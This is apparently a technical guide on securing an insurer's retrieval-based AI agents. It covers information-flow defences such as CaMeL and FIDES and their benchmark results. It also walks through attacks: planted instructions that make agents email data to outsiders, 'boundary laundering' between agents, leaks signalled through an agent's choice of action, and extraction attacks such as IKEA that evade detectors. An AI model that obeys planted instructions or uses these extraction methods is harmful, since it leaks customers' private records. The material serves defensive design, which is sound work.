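The reader rule can also stop emails that a list of approved recipients would allow. Suppose the handler asks for a reply to Ben, and the planted text gets the model to add Ana's details. The list would allow the email because Ben's address is genuine, but the code blocks it because Ben may not read Ana's details. The rule could also have stopped Costello's two-ticket test by counting everyone who can open a ticket as a recipient of whatever an agent writes there.

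The reader rule depends on correct labels as much as the retrieval filter does, so a misfiled medical report would get past both.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind. CaMeL builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and calls tools without seeing untrusted text, and a second model reads that text but has no tools.

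Willison (2025) explains the weakness that CaMeL fixes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planning model never reads the notes, but a second model must extract the address from them. Instructions hidden in the notes can make the second model return the attacker's address instead, so the planned email goes to the attacker.

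If a claims handler asked a CaMeL version of the analyst to email Ben the next step on a claim, it would work like this:

1. The planner sees the handler's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the claim, extracts the next step, looks up Ben's address and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It fetches the claim and labels it.
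3. A quarantined model with no tools reads the claim and returns the next step. The interpreter gives this result the claim's label.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against the insurer's rules. It then sends the email, refuses, or asks a person.

Text planted in the claim can make the quarantined model return the wrong next step, but it can't add another email to the program. CaMeL calls the labels it attaches to data "capabilities", which is confusing because Hardy used the word for references that grant access to a file.

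The split also has a privacy benefit. The planner never receives the records, so the insurer could rent a powerful model for planning and run a smaller one on its own machines to read the claims.

The program is written in a restricted form of Python, which language models write well. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even this subset has features that make it hard to prove where data can flow, and recommends a purpose-built language. A more serious limitation is that the planner must write the program before seeing any data, so it can't handle a request such as "do whatever this letter asks", where the steps depend on the letter.

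### FIDES: hiding values until the planner needs them

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner choose one step at a time. FIDES keeps a running label for everything the planner has read. When a tool returns data that would make this label stricter, FIDES can store the data in a variable and show the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data.

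Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains. The planner can open the variable, but the running label then becomes stricter and may rule out later actions. Or it can have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents in a fixed form. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among the insurer's 12 causes of loss carries at most log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits. Like the insurer's typed requests, such answers cannot contain instructions, so a company may decide to let the planner act on them even though they come from untrusted text.

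The analyst could use this to ask whether Ben's claim description mentions water damage. Ben can still lie about the damage, but he can't use the answer to tell the planner to send an email.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat software. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a plain agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, so the checks provided the security. Hiding data in variables mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under those rules:

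| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Plain, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zeros depend partly on the labelling. The researchers marked as untrusted every type of field that the benchmark's attacks used, so no attack could come from a field they had wrongly trusted. A company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

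The rules were meant to block some of the failed tasks. In many banking tasks, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions, which is hard to distinguish from a successful injection. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o mishandled variable names. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the plain agent under the same checks.

In other researchers' tests, CaMeL provided strong security but left many tasks unfinished. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own competing system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's strict mode stopped all 108 attacks using forged data but completed 36.5% of tasks, compared with 86.5% for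 an undefended agent. In normal mode, a bug that dropped labels let 23.1% of the attacks through.

Rewording an attack shouldn't help against CaMeL, since the interpreter's decisions don't depend on the wording. *AutoDojo* (2026), which rewrites attacks to get past each defence, reaches the same conclusion for systems that track information flow, as long as their rules are correct.

CaMeL also uses more tokens, the units of text that companies usually pay for when they use a model. With GPT-4o, it needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens on AgentDojo, while two other defences that restrict what an agent can do used 2.60 and 2.37 million. Costa and colleagues didn't measure the cost of FIDES, but its quarantined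 queries also add model calls.

The insurer could avoid most of these drawbacks for customers. Its developers have already written a search for each of the 75 typed requests, so it doesn't need a model to plan them. CaMeL or FIDES would be useful for the claims staff's free-form questions, though the lost tasks would be a problem there.

### When one protected agent instructs another

Running CaMeL inside both the router and the analyst wouldn't be enough. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. A user asked the agents to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

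The database agent and the orchestrator followed the same plans as without the attack. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. The planner read the planted instruction and added the email to its own program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that any system of this kind with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data is vulnerable to it, as long as its agents can use a tool's result in a later request.

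The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends to another into two parts. One part contains the instructions, which must not depend on any tool's output, and the other contains labelled variables, which the receiving agent's planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any request that mixes the two.

They ran 949 attacks against each of five models. These are four of the results:

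| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The last improvement matters despite being small, because boundary laundering caused every attack that still succeeded with CaMeL in each agent, and an attacker who knew about this weakness could target it. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without CaMeL, so this benchmark can't show how much CaMeL would help such a model against stronger attacks. The tests used no reader rules and measured only whether planted text could change the agents' plans.

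Most of the drop in task completion came from CaMeL itself rather than from dividing the requests. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also repeated the OMNI-LEAK attack with CaMeL in each agent, and the attack failed in all five trials. Five failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 45%, so CaMeL's design is better evidence of protection than the trial results. Its planner never reads the department field, so it can't follow instructions there to query the private table.

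### Fewer approvals and the first products

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, also working on FIDES, argue that task completion alone is an unfair measure, because companies often require a person to approve an undefended agent's important actions. They counted those approvals. With o3-mini, an agent that asked for approval before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval. FIDES completed 50.1%, and their new system, Prudentia, completed 59.1%.

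Prudentia gives the planner the labels and rules so that it can take them into account when planning. It can also ask a person to endorse untrusted data, after which the data is treated as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, endorsing the email once replaces ten separate approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the benchmark), though it completed slightly fewer tasks.

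Other successors make different compromises. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a model call tools after reading untrusted text if the labels permit it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds checks on a plan before it runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a graphical interface, and these agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

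Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its software kit for building agents. It has also worked with GitHub on experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant. GitHub's server for connecting agents to its data can now label the results it returns.

In the Agent Framework version, data from a tool that developers forget to label counts as trusted and public, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). If the insurer's developers forgot to label the analyst's search tool, the reader rule would treat all 12,000 chunks as public. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted and staff-only would be safer, because a forgotten label would then cause a refused answer instead of a leak.

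This version also has only three levels of confidentiality: public, private and user identity. Ana's letter and Ben's policy would both be private, so the check couldn't distinguish between them. The insurer needs lists of named readers, which Microsoft supports in a separate experimental gateway.

### When the customer is the attacker

Kolluri and colleagues state that FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia all trust the user and defend against instructions planted in data. A public router can't trust the user, because Ben may be the attacker.

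Two of FIDES's usual settings would therefore be wrong for the insurer. FIDES normally labels the user's message as trusted, and it checks the rules before tool calls but not before the final reply. If the retrieval filter failed, Ben could ask for Ana's letter and receive it in a normal reply. Costa and colleagues allow for other labels and for checks on replies, so the insurer should label everything customers write as untrusted and check that the customer is on each reply's list of readers before sending it.

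*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) assumes that the person asking the questions is the attacker. Its system makes the release decision in code that the agent can't influence, which is what the insurer needs.

### Labels that grow until nothing can leave

Each new source can remove readers but never add them. Suppose a claims handler spends a morning in one conversation with the analyst. Once the analyst has read chunks from both Ana's and Ben's files, only staff may read what it writes for the rest of that conversation. If the handler then asks for a simple email to Ana about an appointment, the code blocks it.

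The easiest remedy is to start a new conversation for each customer. Keeping values hidden in variables also helps, because a hidden value doesn't affect the label on the planner's text until the planner opens it. Some researchers have tried to work out which sources influenced an answer and drop the labels of the others. This would let more answers through, but a mistake would release someone's data, so the insurer would be better off repeating the search with fewer sources.

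### Who may make an exception

Some information has to go to people outside its list of readers. For example, if Ana and Ben crash into each other, Ben may need to know the date Ana reported, which only Ana and the staff may read. Releasing it to him is called declassification. The matching exception for trust is called endorsement, which means treating untrusted data as trusted.

Microsoft's sample rule for posting to a Teams channel allows such a release automatically if the request came from a trusted context, and otherwise requires a person to approve it. This stops planted text from triggering an exception. But if the insurer labelled customers' messages as trusted, Ben could trigger one just by asking. Only staff should be able to make exceptions, and only before the agent has read text from outsiders.

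Prudentia supports endorsement but not general declassification. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether to share private data depends so much on the situation that a person should approve each release. For routine cases, the insurer could instead write a narrow rule, such as one that lets customers see the average time a burst-pipe claim takes. That average comes from hundreds of files, so only staff could otherwise read it. Ordinary code should calculate it, because a model could put the amount of Ana's claim in the same field.

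A handler who endorses Ben's claim description also endorses any instructions hidden in it, even ones that are invisible on the page. The reader rule would still protect Ana's data, but the trust rule would no longer stop the agent from changing Ben's claim or making a payment.

Exceptions also make a system harder to audit. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that when FIDES lets a yes-or-no value through, a reviewer can't tell from that run whether it was harmless or a leak. They propose a programming language in which each exception is an explicit instruction that reviewers can find. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks on an agent they built in this language succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and turning those checks on roughly halved CaMeL's score.

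### Leaks through the choice of action

An agent can reveal a secret without copying it. Suppose Ben persuades the analyst to send a thank-you email only if Ana's claim is for more than €10,000. The email contains nothing from Ana's file, but Ben learns whether her claim exceeds that amount by seeing whether the email arrives. Twenty such yes-or-no answers could identify any whole-euro amount from €0 to €1,048,575, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

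Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent this. They consider a complete ban impractical because it would block almost every outside action after the agent had read something confidential. CaMeL catches the simple version because it labels an action according to the data used to decide whether to take it. However, Garby and colleagues found a way around this labelling. In a simplified example, a program starts with a public note saying that Ana's claim is large and erases the note only if the claim is small. When the claim is large, the erasing step never runs, so CaMeL leaves the note labelled as public.

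Ben can also learn about Ana's file from a refusal, if he asks about a particular illness and gets a refusal only when her file mentions it. The insurer should give the same reply whether the check refused an answer or the search found nothing. A working retrieval filter is better, because Ana's file then can't affect Ben's session. The labels are a second defence for customers and the main one for staff, whose searches have to cover everyone's files.

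False data can also steer an agent between actions already in its plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The insurer's program might pay claims under €100 automatically and send larger ones to a person. If planted text makes the quarantined model output €90 instead of €9,000, the program takes the wrong branch without running an unplanned step. So the trust rule has to cover the values that determine the branch as well as the payment details.

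### A router that discards the labels

The insurer could have the analyst label each answer with who may read it and have the router's code check the label against the login session. This would work if an attacker had hijacked only the router's model, but an attacker who controlled the router's code could ignore the labels. Signing the labels would reveal any changes to them, but it wouldn't make the router enforce them.

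Code on the analyst's side must therefore make the check before an answer leaves, using the recipient's identity from the delegated token. It should also ignore any label the router attaches to a request. Microsoft's design sends labels with tool calls, which is useful between machines that trust each other, but a compromised router could label an attacker's text as trusted.

Even then, the check treats a reply sent through the router as a reply to Ben, but an attacker who has seized the router can read the reply before he does. With 12 customers logged in, the attacker can still collect those customers' 240 chunks. The labels permit each of these releases, and the reader rule doesn't count how many answers have already gone out.

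## Copying a database through permitted questions: extraction attacks and query budgets

The reader rule checks one answer at a time, so a patient caller can copy a whole collection through questions that are each permitted. For example, the insurer has 2,000 claims notes that only staff could read until now. Suppose it strips out personal details and lets the analyst use the notes to answer customers' free-text questions, such as how to document water damage. Any customer may get an answer based on a few notes, but nobody outside the company should get them all, because together they show how it settles claims, which a competitor or a fraudster could exploit.

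A retrieval filter can't prevent this because every customer is now allowed to use every note. Copying a database this way is called an extraction attack. The attacker usually has only black-box access, meaning they can send questions and read answers but can't see the search results or the database.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose each question returns k different notes, picked at random from N. One question misses a given note with probability 1 − k/N. If the questions are independent, q of them all miss it with probability (1 − k/N)^q. The expected share of notes returned at least once is therefore

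coverage = 1 − (1 − k/N)^q

For the insurer, N = 2,000 and k = 5, so 1 − k/N is 0.9975.

| Questions | Expected share of the notes returned |
|---|---|
| 20 | 4.9% |
| 277 | 50% |
| 920 | 90% |
| 1,840 | 99% |

Progress slows because the search returns more and more repeats. The first question returns five new notes, but at 90% coverage a question returns an average of only half a new note. An attacker who never got a repeat would reach 90% in 360 questions.

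### What published attacks recovered

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, attacked custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT to which people attach their own files. All 25 that they tried disclosed file contents within two questions. In a second test, 100 questions recovered 41.7% of a 77,000-word book and 3.2% of a 1,569,000-word collection of Wikipedia articles. Although the share taken from the Wikipedia collection was smaller, it amounted to more text, about 50,000 words against 32,000 from the book. The amount an attacker can copy depends mostly on the number of questions and how much text each answer returns, so a store as small as the insurer's can be copied quickly.

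RAG-Thief, another attack from 2024, writes new questions using the text it has already obtained. Tran and colleagues explain that it alternates between exploring new topics and reasoning from leaked passages. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared it with five other attacks, allowing each one 200 questions. RAG-Thief recovered about 1.5% to 12% of a medical collection of 3,633 documents, depending on which model wrote the answers.

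The highest score in that comparison was 88.3%, for an attack from *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) that tries to cover as much of a store as possible. Zhang and colleagues divide the number of documents recovered by the most that the questions could have returned, here 200 × 5 = 1,000, not by the size of the store. The attack recovered about 883 of the store's 577,401 emails, or 0.15%.

A model that leaks little under one attack may leak much more under another. With GPT-5.1 and the same emails, RAG-Thief extracted 3.3% of the maximum and the *Pirates* attack extracted 83.2%. Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more.

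These attacks all tell the model to repeat the retrieved text, an instruction that a filter can be trained to recognise. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) describes an attack that doesn't use this instruction, called the Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack (IKEA). In IKEA, a program asks ordinary-looking questions about the store's subject and collects the facts in the answers. The program notes which topics produced useful answers and moves on to related ones that it has not yet covered.

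Wang and colleagues write that IKEA extracts over 91% of text chunks, but this too is a share of the maximum their questions could return. They asked 256 questions at four documents each, so the maximum was 1,024. A 91% share of that is about 930 of the 112,000 records in their medical store, or less than 1%. On a much smaller store of 1,270 entries about Pokémon, IKEA scored 61%, or about half the store. The coverage formula gives 55% for a store of that size, so it is a reasonable guide to a capable attack on a small collection.

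IKEA's score also counts a document as extracted if the search returned it and the model gave a useful answer, even if the answer used only one sentence of it. Answers matched the wording of the documents only loosely, but the attacker may not need the wording. Wang and colleagues built a substitute medical system from the collected answers, and it identified the right condition in 38% of test cases, compared with 41% for the original. A competitor could use the insurer's notes in the same way without having the exact text of any of them.

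Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tested IKEA independently in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*. Averaged over four datasets, only 24.5% of the documents it retrieved were new, compared with between 38% and 91% in its designers' main tests, without added defences.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Real searches aren't random because some chunks resemble many questions and are retrieved often, while others hardly ever appear. Zhang and colleagues ran the *Pirates* attack for up to 6,000 questions, so we can check the formula over a long run. The last column starts from the measured coverage at 500 questions and extends it as if retrieval were random.

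| Questions | Measured coverage | Coverage if retrieval were random |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| 1,000 | 47.0% | 51.6% |
| 2,000 | 62.7% | 76.5% |
| 3,000 | 72.9% | 88.6% |
| 6,000 | 83.7% | 98.7% |

The attack's results matched the formula's predictions fairly well at first, then fell below them. The attack had not reached 90% even after 6,000 questions. The insurer's figure of 920 is therefore probably too low for this kind of attack, which is safer than being too high.

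Attackers can avoid some of the repeats. Qi and colleagues changed all six attacks in their 2026 benchmark so that each new question also had to differ from earlier ones. The share of new documents rose in every case, from 56.9% to 71.8% for one attack and from 24.5% to 35.5% for IKEA. An attacker needs at least 360 questions to get 90% of the notes, so a cautious designer would plan for between 360 and 920.

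The formula also counts notes that reach the analyst's model, whether or not they reach the caller. Zhang and colleagues found that the recovered share is close to the share of retrieved documents that are new multiplied by the share of questions that get the model to disclose its sources. In one test, these were 68.4% and 85.0%, which gives 58.1%, and the measured result was 57.4%. If only half the questions worked at the insurer, reaching 90% would take about 1,840 questions instead of 920.

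Limits on volume protect the collection as a whole, but they don't help if the attacker wants one particular note, such as the one on when staff refer a claim to the fraud team. A single well-aimed question may retrieve it, so the insurer should leave out any note that would do serious harm if it leaked by itself.

### Filters that look for copying

Filters that stop undisguised extraction attacks can miss disguised ones. Zhang and colleagues used a model to screen incoming queries for extraction attempts, and no existing attack then scored above 2.0% of the maximum. When they disguised the demand for source text as part of a harmless task, the best attack scored 59.6% against the same filter. A second filter, which blocked answers that closely matched the retrieved text, reduced the highest score to 30.0%.

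Ordinary-looking questions are even harder to catch. Wang and colleagues trained one detector on sequences of questions and tested another that looks for shifts in meaning. Both caught nearly all of the RAG-Thief questions. Against IKEA, with the detectors set to flag 1% of normal use by mistake, one caught 3% and the other caught nothing. Allowing 10% false alarms raised these rates to only 24% and 11%, and the insurer would have to accept that many normal cases being wrongly flagged.

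In their 2026 benchmark, Qi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about four defences: blocking suspicious questions, instructing the model to protect private text, asking it to summarise, and requiring a minimum similarity between question and document. Each helped against some attacks, and none gave complete protection. The similarity threshold was the strongest, but setting it high enough to stop nearly all extraction also removed documents that genuine users needed.

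A cap on questions doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Neither benchmark tested one, so the case for caps rests on arithmetic.

### Budgets per customer and overall

A query budget limits how much a caller may learn over many requests. The analyst should keep the count for each customer, using the customer number in the delegated token. Each token lasts a minute, so a count kept per token would restart at zero with every new one.

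With a budget of 20 questions per account, one customer can obtain about 5% of the notes. But an attacker with 46 accounts can ask 46 × 20 = 920 questions and obtain 90%. On a free website, a program could open that many accounts in an afternoon. At the insurer, each account belongs to a policyholder, and 46 is nearly a tenth of its customers, so the attacker would probably need a batch of stolen passwords.

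The period of a query budget matters as much as the number of questions it allows. A single account reaches 90% in 46 days at 20 questions a day, but takes almost four years at 20 a month, by which time many of the notes will be out of date.

Limiting how many distinct notes each customer can receive material from would be fairer than limiting questions. With a limit of 100 notes, a customer who asks six follow-up questions about the same leak uses very little of the allowance, and one account can still obtain at most 5% of the notes. The analyst would have to record which notes it used for each customer. Staff could then also check whether a group of accounts had together received an unusually large share.

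An overall budget caps the total number of questions from all accounts, so extra accounts don't increase it. Suppose customers normally ask 50 questions a day that need the notes, and the insurer sets an overall limit of 100. An attacker with any number of accounts then gets about 50 a day and needs 18 days to reach 90%. Without a limit, the attack could finish the day it starts, since IKEA's program asked its 256 questions in 87 minutes.

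An attacker can use up the overall budget every morning and leave nothing for genuine customers. When it runs out, the insurer would do better to give more restricted answers than to refuse everyone. The two budgets work best together, because the customer's budget limits what one account can take and the overall budget gives staff time to notice a group of coordinated accounts.

### Answers in fixed fields

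The insurer can also reduce what each answer reveals. The analyst might read five notes about burst pipes and return only the usual next step, chosen from a list of 12. Each answer then carries at most 3.6 bits, so 920 answers carry at most about 3,300 bits, or roughly 410 characters of plain text. An attacker would learn something about how the insurer works but could not reconstruct the notes.

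The values must come from a list that the developers wrote, because short answers aren't automatically safe. In Qi and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, attacks extracted more sensitive information per word from documents stored as brief statements linking two things than from the original text, because the statements left out the padding. A field that held a fact copied from a note would have the same effect.

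Summaries are a weaker version of the same idea. On a Vietnamese medical dataset, asking the model to summarise cut one attack's overlap with the source text from 100% to about 4%. But a summary still gives the customer the substance of the text, and the IKEA attack works without the exact wording. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* describes a way to find the valuable parts of an answer by comparing it with a standard model's knowledge. The method was over 90% accurate in tests on a single subject area, so mixing a note's contents with general advice doesn't hide them well.

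Typed requests limit the questions as well as the answers. If the notes were available only through the 48 coverage checks, and each check ran the same search for every customer, the searches could return at most 48 × 5 = 240 notes, or 12% of them, however many accounts were used. Customers would lose the free-text answers that were the reason for sharing the notes, so the insurer might use typed requests only as a fallback when the overall budget runs out.

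### Raw vectors

A budget on answers gives little protection if the attacker can download the embeddings. Schneider (2026), in *RAG security*, reports research in which attackers trained a model to reverse the encoder and recovered 50–70% of the words in the original text from its embeddings. Later work that Schneider describes didn't need access to the original encoder because a substitute was close enough. Names and technical terms are particularly easy to recover because they produce distinctive embeddings.

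Schneider is a security consultant summarising other people's experiments, and the recovery rate surely varies with the encoder and the length of the text. Even so, an attacker could usually work out the meaning of a claims note from half its words. The analyst has no reason to send embeddings to the router, and the router should have no credential for the vector database, where a single export could return all 2,000. Schneider also recommends encrypting stored embeddings, which protects them if a disk is stolen but not if an attacker has a valid login, because the database decrypts them for anyone who logs in.

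Keeping the choice of encoder secret gives a little extra protection. One attack in Qi and colleagues' 2026 benchmark builds strings of words that are meant to land in unexplored parts of the embedding space, and it did well only when attacker and target used the same encoder. Attacks written in normal language worked about equally well whether or not the encoders matched.

### Decoy records

A decoy is an invented record that no genuine customer should need, such as a note about a type of policy the insurer has never sold. A caller who retrieves one may be exploring the whole store. MemPot, a later proposal that shares several authors with *Silent Leaks*, uses decoys to protect an agent's memory.

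If the insurer added 20 decoys to its 2,000 notes and an attacker's searches were random, 20 questions would retrieve at least one decoy about 63% of the time. With 46 accounts, retrieving at least one would be practically certain. The estimate is less reliable for a real attacker, who may keep to subjects that customers do ask about. Decoys become less useful for telling an attacker's questions from genuine ones as the attacker's questions become more ordinary.

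Decoys can also show where a copy came from. If a competitor's chatbot describes the invented policy, the insurer has good evidence that the chatbot used the notes. This works only if the decoy appears in answers, where it could mislead a customer. If the analyst's code logs the decoy and removes it before the model sees it, customers are safe but the copy contains no evidence. An early warning is more useful to the insurer than evidence of copying, so the code should remove the decoys.

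### Adding noise to the search

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a result. Adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a setting. Wang and colleagues tested a form of retrieval with ε = 0.5, which limits the factor to about 1.65. It draws a minimum similarity partly at random and returns the documents above it, instead of always returning the closest ones.

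| Store | IKEA's score, before and after | Average drop in documents retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 93% to 55% | 21% |
| Harry Potter | 85% to 75% | 19% |
| Pokémon | 75% to 55% | 10% |

The last column shows the only drawback they report for this method. They expect worse answers but did not measure accuracy, and the effect of a fifth fewer documents could range from none to large, depending on the question. The benefit is modest. It was largest in the medical store, where the attacker would need about 1.7 times as many questions to collect the same number of documents.

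The mathematical guarantee is also limited. The noise affects which documents the search selects, but the model still receives the full text of each one and can repeat it. The guarantee also weakens with each question because, in the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up. Twenty questions at ε = 0.5 each give a total of 10 and a factor of about 22,000. The insurer would therefore still need a query budget to keep the total low.

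Wang and colleagues did measure accuracy for a cruder kind of noise, which replaced a tenth of the search results with unrelated documents. On the Pokémon store, IKEA's score fell from 61% to 13%, but the system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 94% to zero. Random guessing would score above zero, so the unrelated documents may not be the only cause. On the Harry Potter store, accuracy fell from 91% to 64%, which would still be unacceptable for an insurer.

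### When the attacker has seized the router

An attacker who has seized the router can ignore any limit that it enforces. The same limits on the analyst's side keep working, with varying success:

| Control on the analyst's side | Effect on an attacker who has seized the router |
|---|---|
| Budget per customer | Holds for each customer, but the attacker can spend the budget of everyone who logs in |
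| Overall budget | Holds, though the attacker can use all of it |
| Answers in fixed fields | Holds |
| No access to embeddings | Holds if the router has no database credential |
| Decoys | Raise an alarm but block nothing |
| Noise in the search | Slows copying somewhat |

With 12 customers logged in, the attacker has 12 × 20 = 240 questions, enough to retrieve about 45% of the notes. Once 46 customers have logged in, the expected share is 90%. The attacker doesn't need to steal or buy accounts, because each customer who logs in adds an unused budget. An overall limit of 100 questions a day would keep the expected share to 22% on the first day and below 90% until the tenth.

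Staff could misread a decoy alarm in this case, because the log would list customers who had done nothing wrong. Suspending their accounts would leave the attacker in place. If several customers appear to retrieve decoys within an hour and every token lists the public router as the actor, staff should suspect the router first.

Query budgets protect private records much less, because each customer's file is small. With N = 20 and k = 5, the formula gives 1 − 0.75²⁰, so 20 questions are expected to retrieve 99.7% of one customer's chunks. Two questions are expected to retrieve 44%. A cap low enough to protect the file from a seized router would also stop the customer from using the file.
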